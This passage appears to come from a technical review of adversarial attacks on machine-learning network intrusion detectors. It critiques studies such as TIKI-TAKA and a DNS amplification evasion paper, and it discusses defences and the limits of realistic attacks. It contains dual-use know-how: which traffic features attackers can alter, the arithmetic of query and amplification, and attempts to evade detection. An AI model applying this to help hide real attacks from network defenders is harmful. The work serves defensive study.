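- the same four figures for how long the flow was active and how long it was idle
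- the initial window size in each direction
- packets and bytes per subflow in each direction

Each feature could change by at most 20% of its original value and had to keep its sign. The mean plus or minus the standard deviation had to stay between the minimum and maximum. If a standard deviation was zero, it and the related mean, minimum and maximum had to stay fixed. An altered flow that broke any of these rules counted as a failure.

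The paper calls all 22 features "time-based", but the last six describe window sizes, packets and bytes. These six were among the features the attacks changed most. In the two-class test, the attacks changed packets per forward subflow by 11.5% on average and the initial forward window by 8.5%, compared with about 2% for the times between packets. So the results don't show that an attacker can evade these detectors by changing timing alone.

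Zhang and colleagues attacked 50,000 malicious test flows. The table gives the results for the two-class networks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Mean queries per successful flow | Success rate | Mean change per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 357 | 30.9% | 0.44% |
| Opt-Attack | 9,496 | 26.1% | 3.18% |
| HopSkipJump | 54,093 | 30.5% | 3.22% |
| Boundary | 29,793 | 30.2% | 3.08% |
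| NES | 94,905 | 16.7% | 3.22% |

Pointwise was the best attack on every measure here. Its lower query count matters most, because the attacker has to send a flow for every query. At one query per second, HopSkipJump would take an average of 15 hours to succeed once.

No network was consistently the most robust. The Pointwise attack's success rate against the C-LSTM fell from 35.2% with two classes to 16.5% with fifteen, while its success rate against the CNN rose from 21.9% to 34.8%. Each network's architecture and data were the same in both cases, so the number of classes affected robustness at least as much as the choice of network.

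### What the successes consisted of

Success rates differ greatly from the average for some network attacks. These are the Pointwise success rates against the two-class networks for the nine most common attacks in the sample, each making up about 10% of the flows.

| Network attack | MLP | CNN | C-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS SlowHTTPTest | 99.0% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| FTP password guessing | 68.1% | 0.0% | 51.5% |
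| DDoS HOIC | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Infiltration | 56.1% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| Botnet | 40.2% | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| SSH password guessing | 0.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| DDoS LOIC-HTTP | 6.3% | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| DoS GoldenEye | 1.3% | 19.9% | 3.9% |
| DoS Hulk | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

SlowHTTPTest and FTP password guessing account for about half of the successful evasions against the MLP. Both probably consist largely of refused connections, which would mean that much of the measured evasion involved harmless traffic. The fifteen-class networks could not reliably tell the two attacks apart, and the MLP labeled 54% of SlowHTTPTest flows as FTP password guessing.

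The identical 68.2% for HOIC suggests that one large group of near-duplicate flows passed or failed together. The rules may have helped define that group, since a percentage change leaves a feature at zero if it starts there.

Infiltration flows inflate the success rate for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues, like Alatawi, included flows that the detector missed before any alteration. In the fifteen-class test, the MLP labeled 97% of unaltered infiltration flows as benign. Infiltration contributes nearly 6 percentage points to each network's success rate in the two-class test, and many of these successes probably took one query and no alteration.

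### What the three defences changed

The first defence passed a flow only if all three networks classified it as benign, so an attacker had to fool every one of them. This barely affected performance on ordinary traffic. Recall stayed at about 0.95, and precision was 0.964, compared with 0.967 or 0.968 for the single networks.

The second defence was adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues used FGSM and two iterative versions of it to create about 3.5 million adversarial examples, then retrained the networks on these and the original data. They let the white-box attacks change all the features, within the 20% limit, because a defender would not know which features an attacker might choose.

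The third defence was designed to detect the attacker's queries. For each source address, the detector stored up to 500 recent flows, and another network compressed each flow into three numbers so that similar flows were close together. If the average distance from a new flow to its 200 nearest neighbours fell below a threshold, the detector could block the address. The researchers tested this defence together with adversarial training.

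The table shows success rates against the two-class networks. Except for the voting column, they are averages over the three networks.

| Attack | No defence | Voting | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and query detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 13.9% | 19.5% | 6.1% |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9.7% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Boundary | 30.2% | 8.0% | 19.5% | 5.9% |
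| NES | 16.7% | 11.2% | 17.2% | 0.0% |

Two of the NES entries are doubtful. The entry under voting is 11.2%, but the paper's results by type of network attack imply about 6%. The zero in the last column may belong to Opt-Attack, because the reductions the paper gives alongside these rates fit the five attacks in a different order.

Voting did not reduce Pointwise's success rate on HOIC, which remained 68.2%. A vote helps least when the models share a weakness, as these three networks evidently did. Adversarial training also had mixed effects. It cut Pointwise's success rate against the MLP from 35.7% to 23.8%, but NES's success rate against the C-LSTM rose from 6.3% to 18.8%. Precision after retraining ranged from 0.943 for the voting ensemble to 0.968 for the MLP, so some models raised more false alarms.

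Query detection had the clearest effect. It caught most attacks at the 201st query, the earliest possible point, and raised no false alarms on simulated streams of ordinary traffic. But it tracks each source address separately, so an attacker with many machines might avoid it by spreading the queries among them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they did choose a buffer larger than 200 flows in case an attacker mixed unrelated traffic with the queries.

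The remaining 6% is close to the share of the original successes that came from infiltration. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the flows that still got through needed only one query, so the detector had missed them from the start. They had removed three features that the timing changes might affect, and restoring one of them, the total time between backward packets, raised infiltration detection above 97%. Because the infiltration labels are so unreliable, the restored feature could be a shortcut rather than a real sign of infiltration.

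The researchers repeated the experiment on 10,000 malicious flows from CIC-IDS2017. With all the defences in place, every success rate was zero except on infiltration flows, where four of the five attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against every model. Such a uniform rate suggests that the sample contained only a few infiltration flows.

TIKI-TAKA also gives a rough comparison with white-box attacks. On the two-class networks, FGSM succeeded 68.1% of the time and its basic iterated version 91.4%, both far above the black-box rates. But the white-box attacks could alter every feature, while the black-box attacks could alter only 22, so the gap doesn't show how much seeing inside the model helps.

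### A genetic search that selected features

Thompson and Suomalainen studied a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees. One of their datasets came from a 5G test network in Finland. They call the other "CIC-IDS2019", but they describe traffic recorded in July 2017 with 25 users and link to the institute's page for the 2017 dataset, so it is CIC-IDS2017, not CIC-DDoS2019.

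In the paper's pseudocode, the genetic algorithm chooses which features to keep, although the researchers describe it as evolving adversarial examples. It tried populations of 10 feature subsets over 10 generations and ranked the subsets by the accuracy of a random forest. This reduced the random forest's features from 40 to 29 and XGBoost's from 13 to 8. The researchers then tested ZOO, a score-based attack, which they built once around XGBoost and once around LightGBM, both gradient-boosted tree models.

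| Detector | Accuracy under ZOO built on XGBoost | Accuracy under ZOO built on LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 40% |
| Random forest after genetic selection | 60% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 80% |
| XGBoost after genetic selection | 40% | 100% |

Every figure is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that the test used very few flows, perhaps only five. The paper also reports 100% and 0% for a case labelled "No Model", without explaining how accuracy is possible with no model. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, and accuracy under attack went both up and down, so the results do not support Thompson and Suomalainen's conclusion that robustness from genetic search reduces accuracy. The experiment cannot show whether genetic selection makes tree models more robust, and it provides no evidence about genetic search as an evasion attack.

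### From the 2017 data to the 2018 data

A better test of transfer would use traffic that the substitute has never seen. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, came closer to this than most studies. They trained four detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and a separate MLP, the substitute, on data from the same distribution. They built FGSM and PGD examples against the substitute, corrected invalid values such as negative counts, and tested the examples on the detectors. They then tested the same detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data from 2 March, the day of the botnet attack.

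The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.03, which is 3% of each feature's range. The HopSkipJump results come from 1,000 flows and the others from 20,000.

| Detector | 2017, no attack | 2017, FGSM | 2017, PGD | 2017, HopSkipJump | 2018, no attack | 2018, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.999 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.744 | 0.754 | 0.909 | 0.080 | 0.328 |
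| MLP | 0.982 | 0.710 | 0.350 | 0.921 | 0.674 | 0.638 |
| CNN | 0.941 | 0.725 | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.036 | 0.347 |

On the 2017 data, the MLP failed badly under PGD, probably partly because the substitute was also an MLP. ZOO did little damage, lowering the random forest's accuracy from 0.997 to 0.949 and leaving logistic regression unchanged, but it ran for only 10 iterations and tested four features at each step.

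Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that the random forest was the most stable model, but it may have missed every attack. Its accuracy was 0.8049 under both FGSM and PGD, at all three values of ε tested. About 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 are benign, so a detector that called every altered flow benign would score about the same. The paper doesn't report recall under attack, which would show whether this happened.

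The 2018 results have the same problem even without an attack. About 72.6% of the flows from that day are benign, and the random forest's accuracy was 72.0%. If it was already labeling nearly everything benign, an evasion attack could hide few additional malicious flows. The MLP's accuracy fell only 2 to 4 points on the 2018 data, but its original accuracy was also below the benign share.

The other two detectors did far worse than chance. Random guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, but the CNN was right for only 3.6% of flows. Such consistent errors may come from mismatched features or labels, as well as differences in the traffic. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi take the small changes under attack as evidence that adversarial examples transfer poorly between datasets, but showing this would require a target that could detect the unmodified 2018 attacks.

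### Probing without a direct answer

Ennaji and colleagues object that most black-box attacks depend on repeated queries or on a substitute model that resembles the target. They instead look for indirect signs of how the detector reacts. They tested this approach against a random forest trained on a balanced selection of CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

The attacker first records packet lengths, ports, protocols and timestamps. The attacker then varies features such as packet length in small random steps and sends the altered packets back into the network, while monitoring the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, packet loss and processing delay. A statistical test called change-point detection identifies when these measurements shift. A Granger causality test then checks whether earlier changes in a feature help to predict the shifts. The attacker concentrates further changes on the features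 that these tests select.

This avoids querying the detector for labels, but every altered packet is still a probe that defenders could notice. The approach also assumes access to the detector's processor load and memory use, which an outsider would not normally have. An outsider might measure delays and packet loss if traffic has to pass through the detector, but if the detector only examines a copy of the traffic, even the delays would reveal little. The measurements also reflect the detector's workload, which need not depend on whether it classifies a flow as malicious. For example, a fixed random forest does similar work for every flow.

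The studies differ widely in what they allow the attacker:

| Study | What the detector returns | Queries | Data behind the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Label | 357 to 94,905 per success, depending on the attack | No substitute in the main test; the transfer test used networks trained on the same data |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, FGSM and PGD | Nothing | None | Same distribution as the target's data |
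| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, HopSkipJump and ZOO | Label for HopSkipJump, score for ZOO | Total not reported | The paper is unclear about whether these attacks used the substitute |
| Thompson and Suomalainen | Score | Not reported | Not stated |
| Ennaji and colleagues | No direct answer, only signs such as delay and processor load | Altered packets instead of direct queries | No substitute |

### Why a shared dataset makes transfer look easy

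When the substitute and target models learn from the same public dataset, the attacker starts with most of the information a real outsider would have to discover. Both models use the same features and learn from the same benign traffic. They also learn the same shortcuts, such as Hulk's initial window size, so a change that fools one is likely to fool the other. Labeling errors and near-duplicate flows in the shared data also make attacks likely to transfer.

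Transfer rates varied widely in TIKI-TAKA's test, even under these favorable conditions. Between 22% and 70% of the successful examples built against one two-class network also fooled another. With fifteen classes, the range was 30% to 90%. These figures include flows that the networks had missed before any alteration, which count as transfers if both networks miss them.

Against a private network, the attacker would have to guess which features the detector uses and what normal traffic looks like there. For example, an office that makes nightly backups may have long, heavy flows that its detector classifies as benign, but a substitute trained on the institute's simulated company would be unlikely to learn this. Labeled attack traffic from the private network would be even harder to get. Ennaji and colleagues therefore reject the label "black-box" for a transfer study on CIC-DDoS2019 that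 trained its substitute on the target's own dataset.

Transfer could still work on a private network because many attackers use the same tools with default settings, and companies may train their detectors partly on public data. To measure how well attacks transfer between networks, researchers could train the substitute on one network's traffic and the target on another's, after checking that the target detects unaltered attacks on its own network. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 would be a convenient but easy first test because the same institute built both with the same feature extractor.

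## What did the attack on a DNS amplification detector show?

Mathews, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Create DNS Amplification Attacks*, altered the fields of individual packets, whereas most of the tests described so far altered flow records. They trained a neural network on packets from the DNS part of CIC-DDoS2019, which they wrongly credit to "KDD", to recognize DNS amplification, in which forged queries make resolvers flood a victim with replies. They then attacked the network with one method from image recognition and one from text processing. The text method got every attack past the detector, but it is doubtful that the detector had learned to recognize a DNS flood.

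### From 14 million packets to 16,247

The captures covering the 13 minutes of the DNS attack hold about 14 million packets. Mathews and colleagues read them with Scapy, a Python library, and found 7,620 DNS packets. They kept the parts of the captures that contained these packets, along with some of the other traffic, which left 16,247 packets.

The researchers used a genetic algorithm to choose 15 of 42 packet fields. They replaced each distinct value in a field with a number, a step called tokenization, and rescaled these numbers to between −0.5 and 0.5. For each packet, they built a window of packets that arrived within 30 seconds of each other, and padded shorter windows with neutral packets.

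The detector was a neural network with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps, followed by two ordinary layers. The detector classified 98% to 99% of windows correctly.

The institute labels flows, not windows of packets, so Mathews and colleagues wrote their own rule. They labeled a window as an attack if it contained at least three DNS packets longer than 100 bytes.

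### Were the 7,620 packets part of the flood?

The institute's file for the DNS attack contains 5,071,011 attack flows, according to *Reconstruction-based LSTM-Autoencoder for Anomaly-based DDoS Attack Detection over Multivariate Time-Series Data* (2023). Every flow has at least one packet, so the flood must contain more than five million packets. The 7,620 packets that Scapy found amount to about ten per second. Even if each were 465 bytes, the maximum length that Mathews and colleagues report, the traffic would total only 36 kilobits per second. The network company Akamai describes a real DNS reflection flood that peaked at 12 gigabits and one million packets per second.

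The packet sizes are also inconsistent. Mathews and colleagues cite an average of 1,378.80 bytes for DNS attack packets, but the longest DNS packet in their own data was 465 bytes, so the two figures must describe different packets.

Scapy probably failed to identify the flood as DNS, which would explain both the small count and the short packets. It normally identifies DNS by port 53, the port from which a resolver replies. But the PortMap attack packets that FKIE-CAD reproduces from the same dataset came from ports 648 and 932 to 936, not port 111, which that service normally uses for replies. If the DNS flood also used arbitrary ports, the 7,620 packets would mostly be ordinary lookups by the lab's own computers, and much of the "normal" traffic around them would be the flood. The detector would then have learned to flag ordinary lookups. Only the capture could confirm this.

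### A very low bar for an attack

The label rule would be flawed even if it were applied to the right packets. Its minimum of three 101-byte packets in 30 seconds averages 81 bits per second, which harms nobody, and loading one web page can easily cause that many DNS replies. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021), a study of amplification attacks at an internet exchange, counted traffic as an attack only if a target received more than 1 gigabit per second from at least ten sources. That threshold is too high for a small network, but it is about 12 million times the minimum that Mathews and colleagues set.

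Their rule also doesn't check whether the victim requested the replies. A DNS reply carries the same transaction ID as its query, so Noction's *DNS amplification attacks detection with NetFlow or sFlow* suggests looking for replies whose IDs match no query. Such a rule could distinguish a flood of unrequested replies from the normal DNS traffic of a busy office.

The low threshold for counting a window as an attack also makes the detector's accuracy hard to interpret. DNS packets make up 47% of the data, and a window typically holds thousands of packets, so most windows probably count as attacks. If 98% of them did, a detector that labeled every window an attack would be 98% accurate.

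### Did the test windows repeat the training windows?

Each of the 16,247 packets has its own window, and neighboring windows overlap almost completely. If a window holds 3,000 packets, the window that starts one packet later shares about 2,999 of them. Only 26 non-overlapping 30-second windows fit into 13 minutes, so the data contain far less independent evidence than 16,247 separate examples would.

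Mathews and colleagues put 10,885 packets in the training set and 5,362 in the test set. They don't say whether they split the data before or after building the windows, but they seem to have shuffled it randomly. The test set is exactly 33% of the total, rounded up, and DNS packets make up 46.9% of both sets, matching to within one packet. A split by time would be unlikely to produce such a close match.

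If they shuffled finished windows, almost every test window had a near-copy in the training set. Splitting the packets first would have kept any packet from appearing in both sets, but both would still have contained packets from the same seconds of the same capture. Either way, the test measured how well the detector recognized traffic almost the same as its training traffic.

The chosen fields made memorization easier. Mathews and colleagues wanted features unlikely to bias the training, yet the 15 they kept include both addresses, two identifiers and two checksums. *A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* excluded addresses from the same dataset because such fields are uninformative or artifacts of the simulation. Identifiers can also be specific to one attack. According to SharkFest's *DDoS from the Packet Level* (2021), the packets in many floods share the same IP identifier,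 source port or DNS transaction ID. An engineer can use the shared value to block a flood in progress, but the next flood may have different values.

Tokenization adds another shortcut because it numbers new values in the order they appear, so a field that keeps taking new values gets steadily higher numbers. An IP identifier, which senders often change from packet to packet, can therefore work like a timestamp. Tokenization also hides how close two values are, since two similar packet lengths can receive very different tokens.

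### The elastic-net attack

The method from image recognition is the elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built on the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W). It looks for an altered input x that minimizes:

c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every value of x between 0 and 1

Here x₀ is the original input and t is the target class. The first term and the last one (the squared distance) come from C&W. The new middle term is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, weighted by β. If β is 0, the attack is the same as C&W.

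The squared distance hardly penalizes very small changes, so C&W tends to make many of them. The absolute distance penalizes every unit of change equally, which favors dropping changes that help little. After each gradient step, the attack restores any value that differs from its original by at most β and moves every other value back toward its original by β.

In the earlier linear detector example, C&W changed the three features by −0.076, +0.038 and −0.019. With β = 0.02, one shrinkage step reduces these changes to −0.056, +0.018 and 0. The score is then 0.07, which is still malicious, so the attack continues, now focusing on the two features that affect the score most.

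Chen and colleagues found that, on images, the attack succeeded about as often as C&W and transferred better between models. In the direct tests, they gave the attack full access to the neural network it targeted, as did Mathews and colleagues.

### Swapping characters in numbers

The second method comes from TextAttack, a software library that Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, created for testing language models. An attack in this library has four parts:

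- a goal function, which decides whether the model has made the desired mistake
- constraints on what may change
- a transformation, which produces altered versions of a text
- a search method, which queries the model and keeps the most promising versions

Mathews and colleagues used only TextAttack's augmenters, which Morris and colleagues designed to produce extra training data. An augmenter has a transformation and constraints but no goal function or search, so it never queries the model under attack. One of the two they chose uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words. The other, CharSwapAugmenter, swaps neighboring letters or substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter at random, according to the code in *Augmenter Recipes*. The "TextAttack" result therefore comes from unguided changes, a much weaker attack than the name suggests.

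Packet fields are mostly numbers, so Mathews and colleagues converted each digit to a letter, ran CharSwapAugmenter and converted the result back. They give the range of letters as "a" to "i", which is only nine letters for ten digits, and don't explain what happens when CharSwapAugmenter inserts a letter outside that range.

A one-character change that would be small in a word can be large in a number. The table shows three possible changes to a packet length of 465 bytes. The last column gives the study's measure of change, which is the difference between the old and new values divided by their average.

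| Change | New value | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two digits | 645 | 32% |
| Delete the middle digit | 45 | 165% |
| Insert a 1 after the first digit | 4,165 | 160% |

The deletion also takes the packet below 100 bytes. If that left fewer than three long DNS packets in a window, the window would be benign under the researchers' own rule. Mathews and colleagues don't mention relabeling altered windows, so some of the successes they counted may have been windows the detector classified correctly. It is also unclear whether they changed the original values or the tokens. Changing a token could replace one address or length with an unrelated one.

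### Why the elastic-net change is exactly 200%

Mathews and colleagues define the success rate as the share of attacks that the detector classified as benign.

| Attack | Success rate | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 67.63% | 200.00% |
| TextAttack | 100.00% | 24.95% |

For an original value p and an altered value p′, the change is:

|p − p′| / ((p + p′) / 2)

If p′ is 0, this becomes p / (p/2), which is 2, or 200%, for any positive p. That is the maximum when neither value is negative. An average of 200% therefore means that every value became 0, and Mathews and colleagues confirm that the attack consistently set the packet fields to 0.

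A working elastic-net attack should do nearly the opposite, because its shrinkage step restores original values. One possible cause is that the adapted program shrank the values themselves toward 0 instead of shrinking the changes to them. It might also have returned a blank input whenever its search failed. Mathews and colleagues also describe limits of 0 and 10¹⁰ for inputs they had scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, which is another sign of trouble.

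The success rate of 67.63% is also odd. If every field in every packet became 0, the altered windows would be nearly identical, and the detector should have let through almost all or almost none of them. Differences in padding might explain the rate, but the study doesn't examine this.

The TextAttack average looks modest partly because it covers 15 fields. Completely replacing two fields and leaving the other 13 unchanged would give an average of up to 26.7%, so an average of 24.95% could still reflect drastic changes to a few fields.

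The results also don't show that text methods are better suited to network traffic. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can always try the same random edits as an attacker with none, so a well-built white-box attack should do at least as well. The elastic-net attack's lower score probably reflects how the researchers adapted it. The 100% for random edits more likely means the detector was fragile. Benign windows were still labeled benign after the edits, as were all the attack windows, so the detector was calling practically everything benign. It may have relied on exact combinations of tokens that almost any edit would break.

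Mathews and colleagues consider TextAttack the more practical method because it can keep packet features legitimate, but they concede in their conclusion that the two algorithms "don't necessarily craft realistic packets". This understates the problem with the elastic-net attack, because a packet whose fields are literally 0 has no usable destination address and a stated length shorter than its own header.

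### Who controls the fields?

A detector near the victim sees only the resolvers' replies, which the attacker can influence but does not write. The table groups the 15 fields by who determines them in a UDP reply.

| Fields in the reply | What determines them | Attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| DNS transaction ID, destination port | The resolver copies them from the query | Free choice |
| Source address, packet length | The resolver and its answer | Indirect, through the choice of resolver and query |
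| Destination address, source port | The victim's address and the DNS port, 53 | Almost none |
| IP identifier, IP flags, "recursion available" flag | The resolver's software and settings | Almost none |
| IP checksum, UDP checksum | A calculation over other parts of the packet | None separately |
| Sequence number, acknowledgment number, data offset, urgent pointer | These fields exist only in TCP | None |

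The attacker can freely choose only two of the fields, the transaction ID and the destination port. The most informative version of Mathews and colleagues' experiment would alter only these two. Changing them takes the attacker no extra effort and doesn't reduce the flood, so a detector that failed this test would have a serious weakness. Mathews and colleagues considered which fields could change, but they don't list them or report results for each one.

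A window also contains other people's packets, which the attacker cannot edit. The study doesn't mention limiting the changes to attack packets.

### Shorter replies make a weaker flood

Packet length is the field most closely tied to the harm. An attacker can shorten the replies by sending different queries, but this reduces the amplification. The table extends the earlier example of an attacker who sends 20 megabits of 60-byte queries per second.

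| Reply size | Amplification factor | Traffic reaching the victim | Queries needed for 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 bytes | 50 | 1,000 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |
| 1,379 bytes | 23 | 460 Mbit/s | 44 Mbit/s |
| 465 bytes | 7.75 | 155 Mbit/s | 129 Mbit/s |
| 100 bytes | 1.67 | 33 Mbit/s | 600 Mbit/s |

The attacker would have to cut the original flood by about 97% to stay within the label rule's 100-byte limit. The rule also allows two longer replies per 30-second window, but two replies of 1,379 bytes would average only 735 bits per second, which is too little to flood a target.

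The victim still has to handle about 42,000 replies per second in every row of the table, and a weak server might struggle with that many packets whatever their size. But the main advantage of amplification is volume, and an attacker who edits a length from 465 to 45 in a table of fields is not penalized for losing that volume.

### Press coverage and what the study supports

The researchers altered numerical inputs to a model and did not report sending any packets. The Daily Swig's news report, *Adversarial attacks can cause DNS amplification, fool network defense systems*, made the results sound more practical by describing the researchers as generating packets that passed as benign. Its headline also wrongly says that adversarial attacks can cause the amplification, which this attack was meant to hide.

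The Daily Swig also reports many false positives and false negatives. Mathews and colleagues write of "false positives", but they mean attacks that the detector called benign, which are normally called false negatives. They report that the detector still called most benign traffic benign, so there was no matching surge in false alarms. The Daily Swig says that the researchers had not tested any off-the-shelf detector.

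The researchers' own detector was far from ready for live use. Loading a capture of 100,000 packets took more than six hours, while the flood Akamai describes would deliver that many in a tenth of a second.

The study does show that a detector can score 98% to 99% on its test data and then miss every attack after random edits to its input, so high accuracy is poor evidence of robustness. It also shows that researchers can run attack software designed for images and text on packet data, though the elastic-net results show how easily this can go wrong. It does not show that anyone could hide a working DNS flood. Mathews and colleagues planned to design a new attack for network traffic. More recent work on CIC-DDoS2019, such as *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026), uses a generative network to create adversarial flows.

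Mathews told The Daily Swig that deep-learning detectors are fragile on their own and recommended combining them with a rule-based system. This approach suits DNS amplification well because a rule can match replies to the victim's real queries. The attacker can choose any transaction ID for a forged query, but the rule would still detect that the victim never sent that query.

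## Could real traffic produce the altered features?

Most of the attacks described so far edited numbers in a table of features, not the packets themselves. Such an edit can change a packet length from 465 bytes to 45, but an attacker may not be able to send traffic with the new numbers. That depends on the arithmetic that links the features and on who controls the packets. The altered traffic must also still do harm.

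### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack on a real object must satisfy. They worked mainly with malware, but their conditions also apply to network traffic. If z is the original traffic and T is the attacker's set of changes, T(z) is the altered traffic. The four conditions are:

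- available transformations: T may contain only changes that the attacker can make, such as delaying a packet or padding it with extra bytes
- preserved semantics: T(z) must still do what z did, which researchers check with tests that both versions have to pass
- plausibility: T(z) must look genuine to a person who inspects it
- robustness to preprocessing: T(z) must come through any filter in front of the classifier unchanged, so A(T(z)) = T(z) for every filter A that the attacker should expect

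For password guessing, one could test preserved semantics by checking that the server still receives and answers every guess. A firewall that discards malformed packets is an example of preprocessing. Plausibility probably matters less for traffic than for images, because analysts seldom look at traffic that raised no alert.

These conditions are demanding, but attackers can meet them in some fields. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and automatically produced thousands of working apps that evaded a malware classifier, usually in a few minutes each.

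### One change to the example flow

The example flow from the first section has 10 forward packets of 100 bytes each. Suppose a feature-space attack raises the mean forward packet size to 110 bytes without changing the forward packet count or the total of 1,000 forward bytes. No traffic fits this record, because 1,000 bytes across 10 packets gives a mean of 100. A mean of 110 would require 1,100 bytes for 10 packets, or about 9.09 packets for 1,000 bytes.

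A consistent way to raise the mean is to add 10 bytes to every forward packet. The table shows the case where the server ignores the padding and replies exactly as before.

| Flow feature | Original | Edited record | Padded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forward packet size | 100 bytes | 110 bytes | 110 bytes |
| Smallest and largest forward packet | 100 bytes | 100 bytes | 110 bytes |
| Forward packets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
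| Forward bytes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Mean packet size | about 278 bytes | about 278 bytes | about 283 bytes |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,550 |
| Packets per second | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The standard deviation of packet size also falls by 2.5%, because the two sizes in the flow are now 390 bytes apart instead of 400. The average forward segment size duplicates the mean forward packet size, so the two rise together.

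Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If φ is the software that turns traffic into features, x is the original record and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the real result is:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here η contains the side effects, which can help or hurt the attack because they do not follow the direction the attacker calculated. Suppose a detector's suspicion score falls by 0.01 for each extra byte of mean forward packet size and rises by 0.003 for each extra byte per second. Editing the record to add 10 bytes to the mean packet size lowers the score by 0.10. Padding the real traffic to make the same change also adds 50 bytes per second, which raises the score by 0.15, so the traffic scores 0.05 higher than the original.

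The attacker could bring the rate back to 2,500 bytes per second by stretching the exchange to 2.04 seconds. But packets per second would fall from 9 to about 8.8, and the gaps between packets would grow. If the server answered the padding with an error message, the backward features would change too.

### What a feature-space test can rule out

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose. Such a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can also make every permitted feature change exactly, with no side effects. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but flow records do not, because padding packets to change one feature also changes others.

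Feature-space tests can therefore help rule out attacks. If no permitted change to the record fools the detector, no traffic will fool it either. The failure of a single attack method, such as FGSM, is weaker evidence because the method can miss changes that would have worked.

The constraints must also allow all real traffic, and some published rules are too strict. TIKI-TAKA required the mean plus or minus one standard deviation of certain time measurements to stay between their minimum and maximum. Real measurements can break this rule. If applied to packet sizes, it would reject even the unaltered example flow, whose smallest packet is 100 bytes but whose mean minus one standard deviation is below 80 bytes. Rules that are too strict make a detector look safer than it is, while missing rules have the opposite effect.

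### Which features can an attacker set?

The answer depends on which machines the attacker controls. The table covers the common case in which the attacker opens a connection to a victim's server.

| Attacker's control | Features | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sets directly | Source port, initial forward window size | An unusual window size may slow the server's replies |
| Sets in one direction | Forward packets, forward bytes, duration, longest gap between forward packets | Adding packets, padding or delay is easy, but removing them may remove part of the attack |
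| Influences through the victim's reply | Number, size and timing of backward packets | The server's software decides what to send |
| Cannot set | Protocol and port of the targeted service, the server's initial window size, any mean or rate independently of its packets | The attacker would need a different target or control of the server |

Even an easy change can weaken an attack. A delay hardly matters to someone guessing passwords overnight, but a flood depends on its rate.

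Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) sort features differently in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, a study of networks of connected devices, such as those in smart homes and factories. They treat the flow's duration and the packets and bytes the attacker sends as directly changeable, and totals and rates as dependent on these. They treat the protocol, both ports and everything in the victim's reply as unchangeable.

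This simplification is sensible but too strict in places. A sender can normally choose its own source port, and a different request can produce a different reply. The floods in CIC-IDS2017 received replies of about 11,595 bytes only because they all requested the same page. The scheme is also too permissive in letting the attacker withhold packets or compress their contents, which preserves the attack only if the missing material was unnecessary.

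The changes in Debicha and colleagues' examples are small. A gap of 1 second becomes 1.1 seconds, a flow of 10 packets gains one more, and a 500-byte packet grows to 520 bytes. Their attacker is an outsider who builds a similar network, trains a substitute model on its traffic, and relies on attacks that fool the substitute also fooling the real detector. This is more realistic than training the substitute on the defender's own data. They report successful evasion and a defense that caught most of the altered traffic.

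The table would be different for other network attacks. In a botnet, the attacker may control both the infected machine and the server it contacts, and therefore both directions of the flow. In DNS amplification, the resolvers generate the packets that reach the victim, so the attacker directly sets almost none of their features.

### What can an attacker know?

An attacker who can change a feature still has to know that changing it would help. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker's "power" over five parts of a detector and judge how realistic each kind of power is.

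| Part of the detector | What the attacker might have | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Permission to read or alter it | Unlikely, since the data sit on a protected machine or with an outside vendor |
| Feature set | Partial or full knowledge | Partial knowledge is realistic because detectors use similar features; full knowledge is hard to get |
| Trained model | Its structure and parameters | Very unlikely |
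| Output | Feedback on the attacker's own traffic | Limited feedback is possible; unlimited feedback usually requires buying the same product |
| Depth of manipulation | Ability to alter traffic or feature values | Altering traffic is realistic; altering feature values requires control of the detector |

It is hard for an attacker to get feedback because a detector sends its alerts to the defenders. An attacker could learn which traffic was flagged if the network automatically blocked it, but would have to know that the detector caused the block. Repeated queries also add suspicious traffic, which other defenses may notice.

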